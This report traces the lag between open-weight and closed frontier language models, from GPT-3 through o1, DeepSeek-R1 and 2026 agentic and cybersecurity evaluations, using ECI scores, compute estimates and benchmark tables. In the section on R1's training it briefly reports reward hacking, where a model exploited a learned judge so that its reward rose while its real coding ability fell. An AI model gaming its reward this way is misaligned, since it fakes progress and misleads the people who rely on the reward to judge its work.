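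New private tests can only partly fix this. Anyone can still run the open-weight models of 2023, but once a developer withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can test it on benchmarks written later.

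## How long it took to match GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Any claim that followers have become faster or slower needs a starting point, and three OpenAI models provide one. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Open-weight developers took two to three years to match GPT-3, 12 to 17 months to match GPT-3.5, and 14 to 16 months to match GPT-4. The ranges are wide because it is debatable which model first drew level:

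| Target | Open-weight follower | Months after the target | How it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | 20 | About a ninth of the size |
| | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 | Same size, and comparable by its developer's account |
| | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 | Almost the same size |
| | LLaMA-13B, February 2023 | 33 | Better on most benchmarks |
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | Llama 2-70B, July 2023 | 8 | 3.2 ECI points lower |
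| | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 12 | 1.6 points lower |
| | Llama 3-70B, April 2024 | 17 | 2.3 points higher |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 | 0.3 points lower |
| | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 16 | 2.4 points higher |

Epoch AI published the ECI scores used here with its October 2025 estimate, which also lists the computation used to train many of the models. Epoch's later scores for the GPT-4 generation differ by up to about a point.

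### GPT-3, and why size was the wrong target

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and the first groups to follow it tried to match that size. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, reached 20 billion with GPT-NeoX-20B. Meta then built a model as large as GPT-3 and released it on 3 May 2022 under a non-commercial licence, according to the model card in *OPT* (2022). In July, BigScience, an international research collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters.

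Meta claimed that OPT-175B was comparable to GPT-3 and that developing it had produced a seventh of the carbon footprint, a claim that *μ-MoE* (2025) repeats. But Meta was comparing it with the 2020 version of GPT-3. In January 2022, OpenAI had released InstructGPT, a version of the same size post-trained to follow instructions. OPT-175B had no such training, so at best it matched a model that OpenAI had already improved on.

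A much smaller model gave a clearer result. Meta's LLaMA-13B, released in February 2023, outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of its parameters, as *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) recounts. The amount of training text explains much of this. Training a model of this kind takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of text:

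training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI estimates that training took 7.8 × 10²² operations for LLaMA-13B and 3.2 × 10²³ for InstructGPT. By the formula, LLaMA-13B trained on about 1 trillion tokens and the GPT-3-sized InstructGPT on about 300 billion, so Meta used about three times as much text and a quarter of the compute. DeepMind had shown in March 2022 that a smaller model trained on more text could beat a larger one, when its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat its 280-billion-parameter Gopher with similar training compute.

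Open-weight developers therefore matched GPT-3 after 23 months if Meta's claim for OPT-175B holds, and after 33 months if it doesn't.

### GPT-3.5

OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, on 30 November 2022. Less than eight months later, Llama 2-70B came within about three points of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixtral 8x7B, which saves computation by using only some of its parameters for each token, came within two points in December 2023. The GPT-3.5 Turbo score comes from a November 2023 version, and the original may have been weaker or stronger. The two-point gap is small enough that Mixtral may well have been as good as the original ChatGPT, released a year earlier.

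*ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023), a survey of open models, reported that most people in late 2023 still believed Llama 2 and its peers trailed GPT-3.5. The best open models already beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on some standard tests, but the belief had some basis. Llama 2-70B was far behind GPT-3.5 on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues use, half of which is mathematics and code.

Even so, an open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo sooner than the 17 months they report. Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B, a larger model, in April 2024, 13 and a half months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on all five of the general and coding tests listed in Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). By July 2024 even Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama was about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, ahead on three of the five tests and roughly a point behind on the other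 two.

### GPT-4

GPT-4 opened a much larger gap. When it was released in March 2023, the best open-weight model with an ECI score was LLaMA-65B, 14.7 points below it. Llama 2-70B narrowed the gap to 9.2 points in July, Mixtral 8x7B to 7.6 in December, and Llama 3-70B to 3.7 in April 2024. DeepSeek-V2 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B then came within a third of a point. On 23 July 2024, Meta released two models that passed GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by a tenth of a point and the 405-billion-parameter version by 2.4 points.

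Individual tests give a similar date. In release-day notes on *LLaMa*, Andy Matuschak wrote that it took about 16 months for an open-weight model to match the original GPT-4 on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Llama 3.1-405B beat it by about two points on MMLU and by 22 on HumanEval. The MMLU margin is overstated because Llama wrote out its reasoning steps, while OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with five worked examples in the prompt. When Llama was tested the way GPT-4 had been, its lead was under one point.

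Meta compared its model with a GPT-4 version from January 2024 and with the newest closed models:

| Test | Llama 3.1-405B | GPT-4, January 2024 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| MMLU, with reasoning steps | 88.6 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
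| HumanEval (code) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |

Llama beat GPT-4 in all five rows and fell slightly short of GPT-4o in four. These are a developer's own figures, but Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* also shows the model performing about as well as GPT-4o. Llama scored 51% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 51% for GPT-4o.

"GPT-4" refers to several versions, because OpenAI kept updating the model. On the ECI, the June 2023 version scored 3.5 points below the March version. DeepSeek-V2 clearly beat the June version 11 months after that version came out.

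Closed rivals needed most of a year too. Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023, claiming better results than GPT-4 on most tests, but didn't open it to subscribers until 8 February 2024, almost 11 months after GPT-4. Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, just under 12 months after GPT-4, and it scored 126.8 on the ECI against GPT-4's 125.6. DeepSeek-V2 came within a third of a point of GPT-4 two months after Opus, and Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-4 less than five months after Opus.

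Most of the 16 months had little to do with whether a developer published its weights, because two of the best-funded laboratories in the world, which did not intend to publish theirs, took about three-quarters as long to match GPT-4. All of these intervals start from GPT-4's public release, months after OpenAI finished training it.

### What Epoch AI concluded in November 2024

Epoch AI's *How far behind are open models?* was the first broad attempt to measure the lag. The WeirdML team later used the same title for its own study. Time reported on 5 November 2024 that Epoch AI's researchers had analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared the top open and closed models on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and on the computation used to train them, which had historically been a good guide to capability.

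The lag ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark, and Epoch AI repeated that range in August 2025. Ben Cottier, who led the study, summarized the lag as about one year. The most prominent case was Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 16 months to match the first GPT-4.

The lag between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B is also 16 months when measured by training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵. The lag in compute can differ from the lag in scores because better methods let a later model reach the same score with less compute. DeepSeek-V2 nearly equalled GPT-4's score with about a twentieth of the compute, two months before Meta matched GPT-4's training compute.

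A lag of one year was a reasonable estimate at the time, but it covered almost only the pretraining era, since OpenAI had released o1-preview just eight weeks earlier. Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models. *Time* wrote that Llama 4 might shrink it further if Meta released the weights. Meta released them in April 2025, but by then DeepSeek had already narrowed the gap.

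Epoch AI's later averages of three and four months are not directly comparable with the one-year figure. They use a single index and a more lenient rule for what counts as a match, and the three-month average covers much of the same history as the one-year figure, so the difference does not show that the lag fell by two-thirds.

### Why 16 months and 71 days are both right

Raschka puts Llama 3.1-405B 71 days behind the frontier at its release on 23 July 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4o exactly 71 days earlier, on 13 May. This is consistent with the two models' ECI scores, 128.1 for Llama and 128.4 for GPT-4o.

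The 16-month figure counts from GPT-4 instead, so it also includes the time the frontier took to rise from GPT-4's level to Llama's:

time since GPT-4 (16.3 months) = time from GPT-4 to GPT-4o (14.0 months) + Llama's lag behind GPT-4o (2.3 months)

In those 14 months the best closed score rose by only 2.8 points. A slightly weaker Llama would therefore have had a very different lag:

| If Llama 3.1-405B had scored | First closed model at that level | Lag |
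|---|---|---|
| 128.1, its actual score | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 2.3 months |
| 127.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, 9 April 2024 | 3.5 months |
| 126.5 | Claude 3 Opus, 4 March 2024 | 4.6 months |
| 125.5 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 16.3 months |

The middle rows are the least certain because Epoch AI had no scores for the first GPT-4 Turbo versions of November 2023 and January 2024. Raschka's chart also begins in May 2024, so it can't show whether an earlier closed model had reached Llama's level on the Progress Index. If one had, the lag on that index was longer than 71 days.

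The frontier also moved slowly on an unrelated test. *clembench-2024* (2024) describes a benchmark in which language models play conversational games. The best closed model's score stayed the same from June 2023 to May 2024, apart from corrections to the scoring code, and the new GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo. Over the same 11 months, the best open-weight model went from 55 points behind the best closed model to 25 points behind. Part of that gain came from open models learning to follow the games' formatting rules, so it overstates how much they improved at playing the games.

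### Whether later followers were faster

Because the frontier rose slowly in the pretraining era, followers could take a long time to match an older model while staying close to the frontier. Llama took 16 months to match its target, but it arrived only about 2.3 months behind the frontier and about 2.8 points above the target. At the reasoning era's pace of 14 points a year, the frontier gains 2.8 points in 2.4 months. A follower in the same position would then match the target in 4.7 months (2.3 plus 2.4), although it would be no closer to the frontier than Llama was.

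Kimi K3.1 Pro's figures look similar, as it came 148 days after Claude Fable 5 and was 64 days behind the frontier. The time to match a chosen target has fallen by more than two-thirds since Llama 3.1-405B, while the lag behind the frontier has fallen by a week.

Catch-up time also depends on the size of the initial gap. Between LLaMA-65B and Llama 3.1-405B, the best open-weight score rose by about 12 points a year. At that rate, closing the 14.7-point gap between open models and GPT-4 would take about 15 months, which is close to the actual time. When o1-mini appeared, it was less than eight points ahead of the best open-weight model. Open-weight models could have closed that gap in about eight months at the same rate.

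That is close to the 8.5 months Cloutier and colleagues report for the reasoning era, so a smaller gap could explain all of their first halving. On the ECI, however, DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-mini after only four months, about twice as fast as expected at the old pace. This division between a smaller gap and faster followers is rough, because ECI points may not be equally hard to gain at different levels of the scale. Still, 16 or 17 months is a poor baseline for the speed of followers unless the comparison accounts for the size of the jump they had to match.

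### What held followers back

Followers in 2023 could afford far less computation than OpenAI. LLaMA-65B, the best open-weight model when GPT-4 appeared, had used less than a thirtieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Epoch AI's figures for the models that followed show how the shortage eased, and also that computation was only part of the problem:

| Model | Training compute, in units of 10²³ operations | ECI |
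|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 5.5 | 110.9 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 210 | 125.6 |
| Llama 2-70B, July 2023 | 8.1 | 116.4 |
| Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 38 | 113.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 7.7 | 118.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 10 | 125.3 |
| Llama 3.1-70B, July 2024 | 79 | 125.7 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 380 | 128.1 |

Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, used almost five times as much computation as Llama 2-70B but scored nearly three points lower. Mixtral beat both with slightly less computation than Llama 2-70B. Besides money for chips, developers needed to know which data to use, how to design the model and how to run the training, and in 2023 few groups outside the leading laboratories had that knowledge.

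Training data made a large difference to Meta's models. Llama 3-70B had the same number of parameters as Llama 2-70B but used almost ten times the training compute, which means it trained on almost ten times as much text. It scored 5.6 points higher, although some of that gain came from post-training, because Epoch AI scored the base version of Llama 2. Three months later, Llama 3.1-70B scored another 3.8 points higher with no increase in Epoch AI's estimate of training compute. *The State of the Art Is Open*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits much of Llama 3.1's success to systematic work on the training data. Meta published how it had produced the fine-tuning examples for each kind of task, including attempts that failed, so the next company trying to catch up could avoid some of the same mistakes.

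The shortage of money for compute has continued beyond the pretraining era. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. If a lack of compute alone determined the lag, MiniMax and Zhipu should have continued to lag far behind.

Some organisations had the money and experience to match GPT-3 but kept their models private. By April 2022 DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft with Nvidia had each trained a language model larger than GPT-3, all of which Epoch AI lists as unreleased. Google's PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and the first open-weight model in Epoch AI's data to exceed PaLM's compute was Falcon-180B, 17 months later. Part of the open-weight lag behind GPT-3 therefore reflects decisions not to release models, made by companies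 that could have closed the gap sooner.

Meta could afford to release its models' weights. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, unlike that of the closed developers. Mistral did sell access, so its choice was harder. It published Mixtral's weights in December 2023 but offered its next flagship, Mistral Large, only as a paid service in February 2024. On 24 July 2024 it released the weights of Mistral Large 2, which had an ECI score of 127.4, above GPT-4's, but the licence ruled out commercial use. If Meta had not released Llama 3.1's weights, researchers would have waited one more day for an open-weight model better than GPT-4, and businesses would have waited longer.

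## The interval from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Open-weight developers took 16 months to pass GPT-4. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek (2025) released R1 and claimed that it performed "on par with OpenAI-o1". The catch-up took between 34 and 258 days, depending on the definition, because OpenAI released o1 in stages, DeepSeek later updated R1, and the January version equalled o1 on some tests but not on others.

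### The order of releases

| Date | Event | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini, and publishes scores for the unreleased o1 | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek adds R1-Lite-Preview to its chat service | 69 |
| 27 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview is available to download | 76 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 in ChatGPT | 84 |
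| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI offers developers a newer version of o1 | 96 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google releases Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as an experiment | 98 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 but does not release it | 99 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1 | 130 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI releases Grok 3 | 158 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |
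| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek publishes the updated R1-0528 | 258 |

DeepSeek released its first rival to o1-preview, R1-Lite-Preview, ten weeks after o1-preview came out. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the new model had reached o1-preview's level on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH. The company's figures, reported in the newsletter *DeepSeek Takes On OpenAI, Robots Fold Laundry, Amazon and Anthropic Expand Partnership*, put R1-Lite-Preview ahead on three of six tests, including AIME, where it scored 52.5% to o1-preview's 44.6%. One user commenting on the forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* found the two models equal at school competition problems but DeepSeek's weaker elsewhere. DeepSeek had promised to publish open models but had not yet done so.

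Alibaba published the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview a week later. Willison (2024) noted in *QwQ* on 27 November that anyone could download them under a permissive licence. According to DeepInfra's *QwQ-32B-Preview*, the model scored 50.0% on AIME and 90.6% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Both scores are higher than o1-preview's, but the model's 65.2% on GPQA Diamond is eight points lower.

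OpenAI released the full o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December, the date on the accompanying safety report (OpenAI, 2024). On 17 December it gave developers a version with further post-training, which scored 79.2% on AIME (OpenAI, 2024). On 20 December it previewed o3, the last in a run of daily announcements listed in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Recap*. DeepSeek released R1 a month later, so it was catching up with o1 after OpenAI had already shown o1's successor.

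### Which lag the scores support

DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares R1 with the December version of o1. The table adds OpenAI's figures for o1-preview and, on SimpleQA, for o1:

| Test | o1-preview | o1, December version | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 85.5% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
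| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | – | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating (contest programming) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 41.3% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 42.4% | 42.6% | 30.1% |

R1 and o1 scored about the same in mathematics and contest programming. R1's lead on AIME was about a tenth of a question on the 15-question exam. DeepSeek ran its own tests of R1 but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, explaining that o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China. Because the comparison wasn't controlled, differences of a point or two mean little.

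R1 had not caught up everywhere. It was 12 points behind o1 on SimpleQA and eight behind on Aider, and it scored below even o1-preview on GPQA Diamond. But DeepSeek also published R1-Zero, an experimental model from an earlier stage of the project, which equalled o1 on GPQA Diamond with 75.8%. R1-Zero was much worse at following instructions, which made it a poor substitute for o1 in ordinary use.

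R1's tie with o1 on SWE-bench Verified is less impressive because o1 didn't have the top score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training of this kind, scored 50.8% in DeepSeek's table, slightly above both.

Broader measures also put R1 close to o1. On 24 January, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's human-preference ranking, after a statistical correction for style. Artificial Analysis (2025) recorded R1 as the first open-weight model to reach second place on its index. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* gives the January model a score of 139 on the current version of the ECI, two points below the 141 that Epoch AI's *o1* gives for o1. Cloutier and colleagues found the largest deficit, 12.1 points on their composite.

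The May update, R1-0528, removed most of these gaps. It scored 91.4% on AIME, 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 71.6% on Aider, according to The Decoder, and 81.0% on GPQA Diamond, according to NVIDIA's copy of the model card. All four are above o1's December scores. R1-0528 also matched o1's score of 141 on the ECI. It remained far behind only on factual recall, where it did slightly worse than the original R1. By then o1 was no longer the leader, and R1-0528 entered the ECI in seventh place.

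Each possible lag therefore corresponds to a different achievement:

| Follower and target | Lag | What the follower had matched |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-preview | 76 days | Competition mathematics |
| R1 and o1-preview | 130 days | Mathematics and programming, by a wide margin |
| R1 and o1 | 34 to 46 days | Mathematics and contest programming |
| R1-0528 and o1 | 162 to 174 days | Most tests, and the overall ECI score |
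| R1-0528 and o1, counted from o1-preview | 258 days | The same |

The shorter figure in each range is measured from 17 December, when developers got the newer version of o1, and the longer one from 5 December, when ChatGPT users got the first full version.

The familiar figure of 130 days, or 4.3 months, fits none of these matches well. In mathematics, it is too long as an estimate of the time taken to catch up with o1-preview, because QwQ had already passed that model in November. R1 was nearly twice as accurate as o1-preview on AIME, so the natural comparison is with the full o1, which had been publicly available for only five to seven weeks when R1 came out.

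The interval could still arguably be measured from September. On the day it released o1-preview, OpenAI also published scores of 74% on AIME and 95% on MATH for the full o1, which it was not yet ready to release. DeepSeek therefore needed 130 days to exceed results that OpenAI had already obtained. This is a fair measure of how far DeepSeek's research trailed OpenAI's, or at least a minimum, but it includes 84 days when no outsider could use the full model.

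Cloutier and colleagues' figure of 258 days, or 8.5 months, is harder to justify as a lag in public capability. They ran closed models through the developers' APIs, and OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its API, so the "o1" they tested was probably the full model, released 12 weeks after the start of their 258-day interval. The best-supported estimate of the lag is five to six months for an all-round match and five to seven weeks for mathematics and contest programming.

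### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two models built on V3-Base. R1-Zero was an experiment in using reinforcement learning alone, and R1 was the version meant for users.

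For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on good answers and trained V3-Base on checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. A correct mathematics answer, for example, earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. DeepSeek did not reward any particular way of reasoning, but it gave a second reward, with equal weight, to answers that kept the reasoning and the final answer in separately marked parts.

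DeepSeek avoided using another language model to judge answers to these problems. A model in training can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, raising its reward without getting better at the task. This happened later when DeepSeek used a learned judge of helpfulness, and the reward kept rising while the model's Codeforces results fell.

The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. The model writes a group of *G* answers, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

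*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the steps in that answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. Suppose four are correct and, for simplicity, only correctness earns a reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success on a hard problem has a strong effect. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem.

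Two safeguards keep the training stable. One limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. The other penalizes the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model to predict how much reward an answer will receive. That model is usually about as large as the one in training, so GRPO saves much memory and computation by using the group's average instead. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), compares the two algorithms on a much smaller model. GRPO was clearly better than the older algorithm at the latter's default setting, but carefully tuning the older algorithm nearly closed the gap. GRPO's main advantage was that it took less memory and computation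 and was easier to use.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and the model was weak at tasks outside its training, such as writing.

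To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of long worked solutions. R1-Zero had produced the raw solutions, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more on that pattern, and people checked the results.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
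3. It had the resulting model write many new answers, kept the best, and added material on writing and other general tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the total at about 800,000 examples, which DeepSeek used for another round of fine-tuning.
4. It ran a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, adding rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 because of the problem with learned judges.

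These stages did little for mathematics. The first one temporarily lowered the AIME score to 59%, and the finished R1 scored only two points above R1-Zero. R1's skill in mathematics, the area of o1's advance that had attracted the most attention, thus came almost entirely from one round of reinforcement learning on a good base model. The stages improved other skills much more. From R1-Zero to R1, the score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 47% to 83%, and the score on the Aider coding test rose from 12% to 53%.

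### What the reported cost leaves out

DeepSeek puts the cost of this training at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, R1 took 41,000, and producing the fine-tuning data took 5,000, for a total of 147,000. The two training runs together used 512 chips for about 278 hours, or less than 12 days, a small fraction of what pretraining a leading model requires.

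The largest omission from the $294,000 is the pretraining of V3-Base, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula, counting only the parameters in use for each token. That is roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and four times its estimate for Llama 2-70B. The $294,000 also excludes salaries, abandoned runs, and the experiments that DeepSeek first ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips. It is a reasonable price for repeating the last step once the method was known, but a developer starting from nothing in September 2024 would have needed far more.

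The two runs would take about one-eleventh of the 130 days, which helps to explain the speed. Computing time for the final training can't have held DeepSeek back, so most of the interval must have gone to other work, such as experiments, preparing problems and checkers, and finishing V3.

### The closed rivals' first reasoning models

DeepSeek, which published R1's weights, was no slower than OpenAI's closed rivals. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a month before R1, but it was an experimental model in Google's smaller, faster line. xAI released Grok 3 four weeks after R1, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week later. By contrast, Google and Anthropic had both matched GPT-4 months before any open-weight developer did.

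A lab's first reasoning model does not necessarily match o1, and none of these three is among the record-setting models in Epoch AI's index. By the index's dates, o1 kept the lead until 31 March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it, 104 days after the December version of o1 and 200 days after o1-preview. OpenAI released o3 just over two weeks later. By this measure, Google, the best-funded rival, took over three months to beat o1 overall. DeepSeek took five to six months to equal it, although R1's release in January had made DeepSeek look faster than Google.

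### Whether the case is typical

R1 is a weak basis for predicting how fast followers will match later advances. Reasoning training was new in 2024, and the leaders had put much less computing power into it than they did later. OpenAI's charts for o1 show accuracy rising steadily as training computation multiplies, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computation as the last. A company with 512 chips to spare can match the first few gains more easily than the next few.

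The o3 case fits this explanation. On the ECI, DeepSeek matched o1 in a little over five months, but no Chinese model passed o3 for about nine months. Chip shortages are only one possible cause. Two cases can't establish a trend, but they suggest that the early weeks of 2025 were unusually favourable for followers.

DeepSeek also had a suitable base model when it needed one. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that already occur. If a model solves a problem one time in six, a group of 16 attempts has a 95% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If it solves the problem one time in a hundred, the chance is 15%, and the model learns nothing from most groups. V3-Base solved 15.6% of AIME problems before any reasoning training, while OpenAI had reported 9.3% for the finished GPT-4o. DeepSeek attributes part of this advantage to the large amount of mathematics and code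 in V3's training text. It also acknowledges that the text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them on purpose.

The 130 days between the two releases probably understate how long DeepSeek spent developing the method, because its work began before o1-preview appeared. Its researchers had published GRPO months earlier, in early 2024. DeepSeek also released a working preview only 69 days after o1-preview, which suggests the project was already under way, though DeepSeek has not said when it began. OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it from the product.

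The choice of tests also shortened the apparent lag. DeepSeek trained R1 on 26,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, 17,000 programming-contest problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. AIME, Codeforces and GPQA Diamond use much the same formats. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to test, and it reports no large improvement over V3 in that area. R1 couldn't use tools such as a search engine, while the December o1 could call outside software and interpret images. A comparison that gave more weight to these tasks would have put R1 further behind.

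Some evidence suggests that R1 had not simply memorized the answers. DeepSeek took its mathematics training problems only from contests held before 2023 and removed text that overlapped with the tests, although it concedes that this filter would miss paraphrases. On the 2024 Chinese national mathematics olympiad, which took place after V3's training data cutoff, R1 scored 79% and o1-mini scored 68%. R1 was capable at competition mathematics, but its abilities were narrower than o1's.

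Other developers' results partly address the objection that R1 is a single case. Alibaba and Google each released a reasoning model within 100 days of o1-preview, so several teams could clearly use the basic idea. But DeepSeek's was the only open-weight model that winter to match the full o1 in mathematics. Meta had published the best open-weight model in July 2024 and had far more computing power than DeepSeek, yet its Llama 4 Maverick disappointed in April 2025. The open-weight lag measures only how long the fastest follower took, so if DeepSeek had been as slow as Meta, the same method would have appeared much harder to match.

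## Whether open models fall further behind on agentic tasks

DeepSeek's R1 equalled o1 on short problems, but those results gave little idea of how well it would do on computer tasks that take hours. Since January 2025, open models may have kept up on short questions while falling behind on long tasks that use tools. That would help explain why some analysts see a widening gap and others don't.

A fair test would give the same models short and long tasks in one subject. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for cybersecurity and published the results in July 2026.

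### Short and long tasks in cybersecurity

Each short task tests a particular skill. AISI used 70 of them. The easiest are for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest are for specialists with at least ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The long exercises take place in simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a chain of dependent steps on its own. The main exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran it ten times with most models, allowed 100 million tokens per run, and counted the steps each model completed.

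On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. On the long exercise, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched a model five months older on the short tasks, but on the long exercise it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in cybersecurity even when new.

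The difference for GLM-5.2 is only one Anthropic release, and Opus 4.6 came out less than two and a half months after Opus 4.5. AISI found broadly similar results on its other long exercises, but it has far fewer long exercises than short tasks and treats them as weaker evidence.

In earlier internal tests, AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. AISI doesn't split that range by task length, but it chose the 70 short tasks because older models had also taken them, so the range is probably best compared with the new short-task lags of four and five months. By that comparison, the gap on short tasks has narrowed. There is no separate 2025 figure for the long exercises, so these results don't show whether the lag of nearly seven months on them is an improvement.

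The 2025 range also begins in the month DeepSeek released R1. If R1 was among the models tested, it was at least six months behind in cybersecurity even though it had already matched o1 in mathematics.

### Two American assessments

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published the same month, agrees with AISI's result for short tasks. It puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, a lag of four months, and level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. Every cyber task was agentic, so the lag here was shorter on agentic tasks than overall. But CAISI calculated the two ratings separately, and the two-month difference may not mean much.

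The scores on individual tests favour the opposite view. Claude Opus 4.8 was less than three weeks old when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and Z.ai placed its own model roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding:

| Benchmark | Agentic? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 42% | 61% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 75% | 87% | 81% |
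| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | Yes | 21% | 38% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Yes | 39% | 48% | 71% |
| FrontierScience | No | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Average of three mathematics contests | No | 97% | 97% | 98% |

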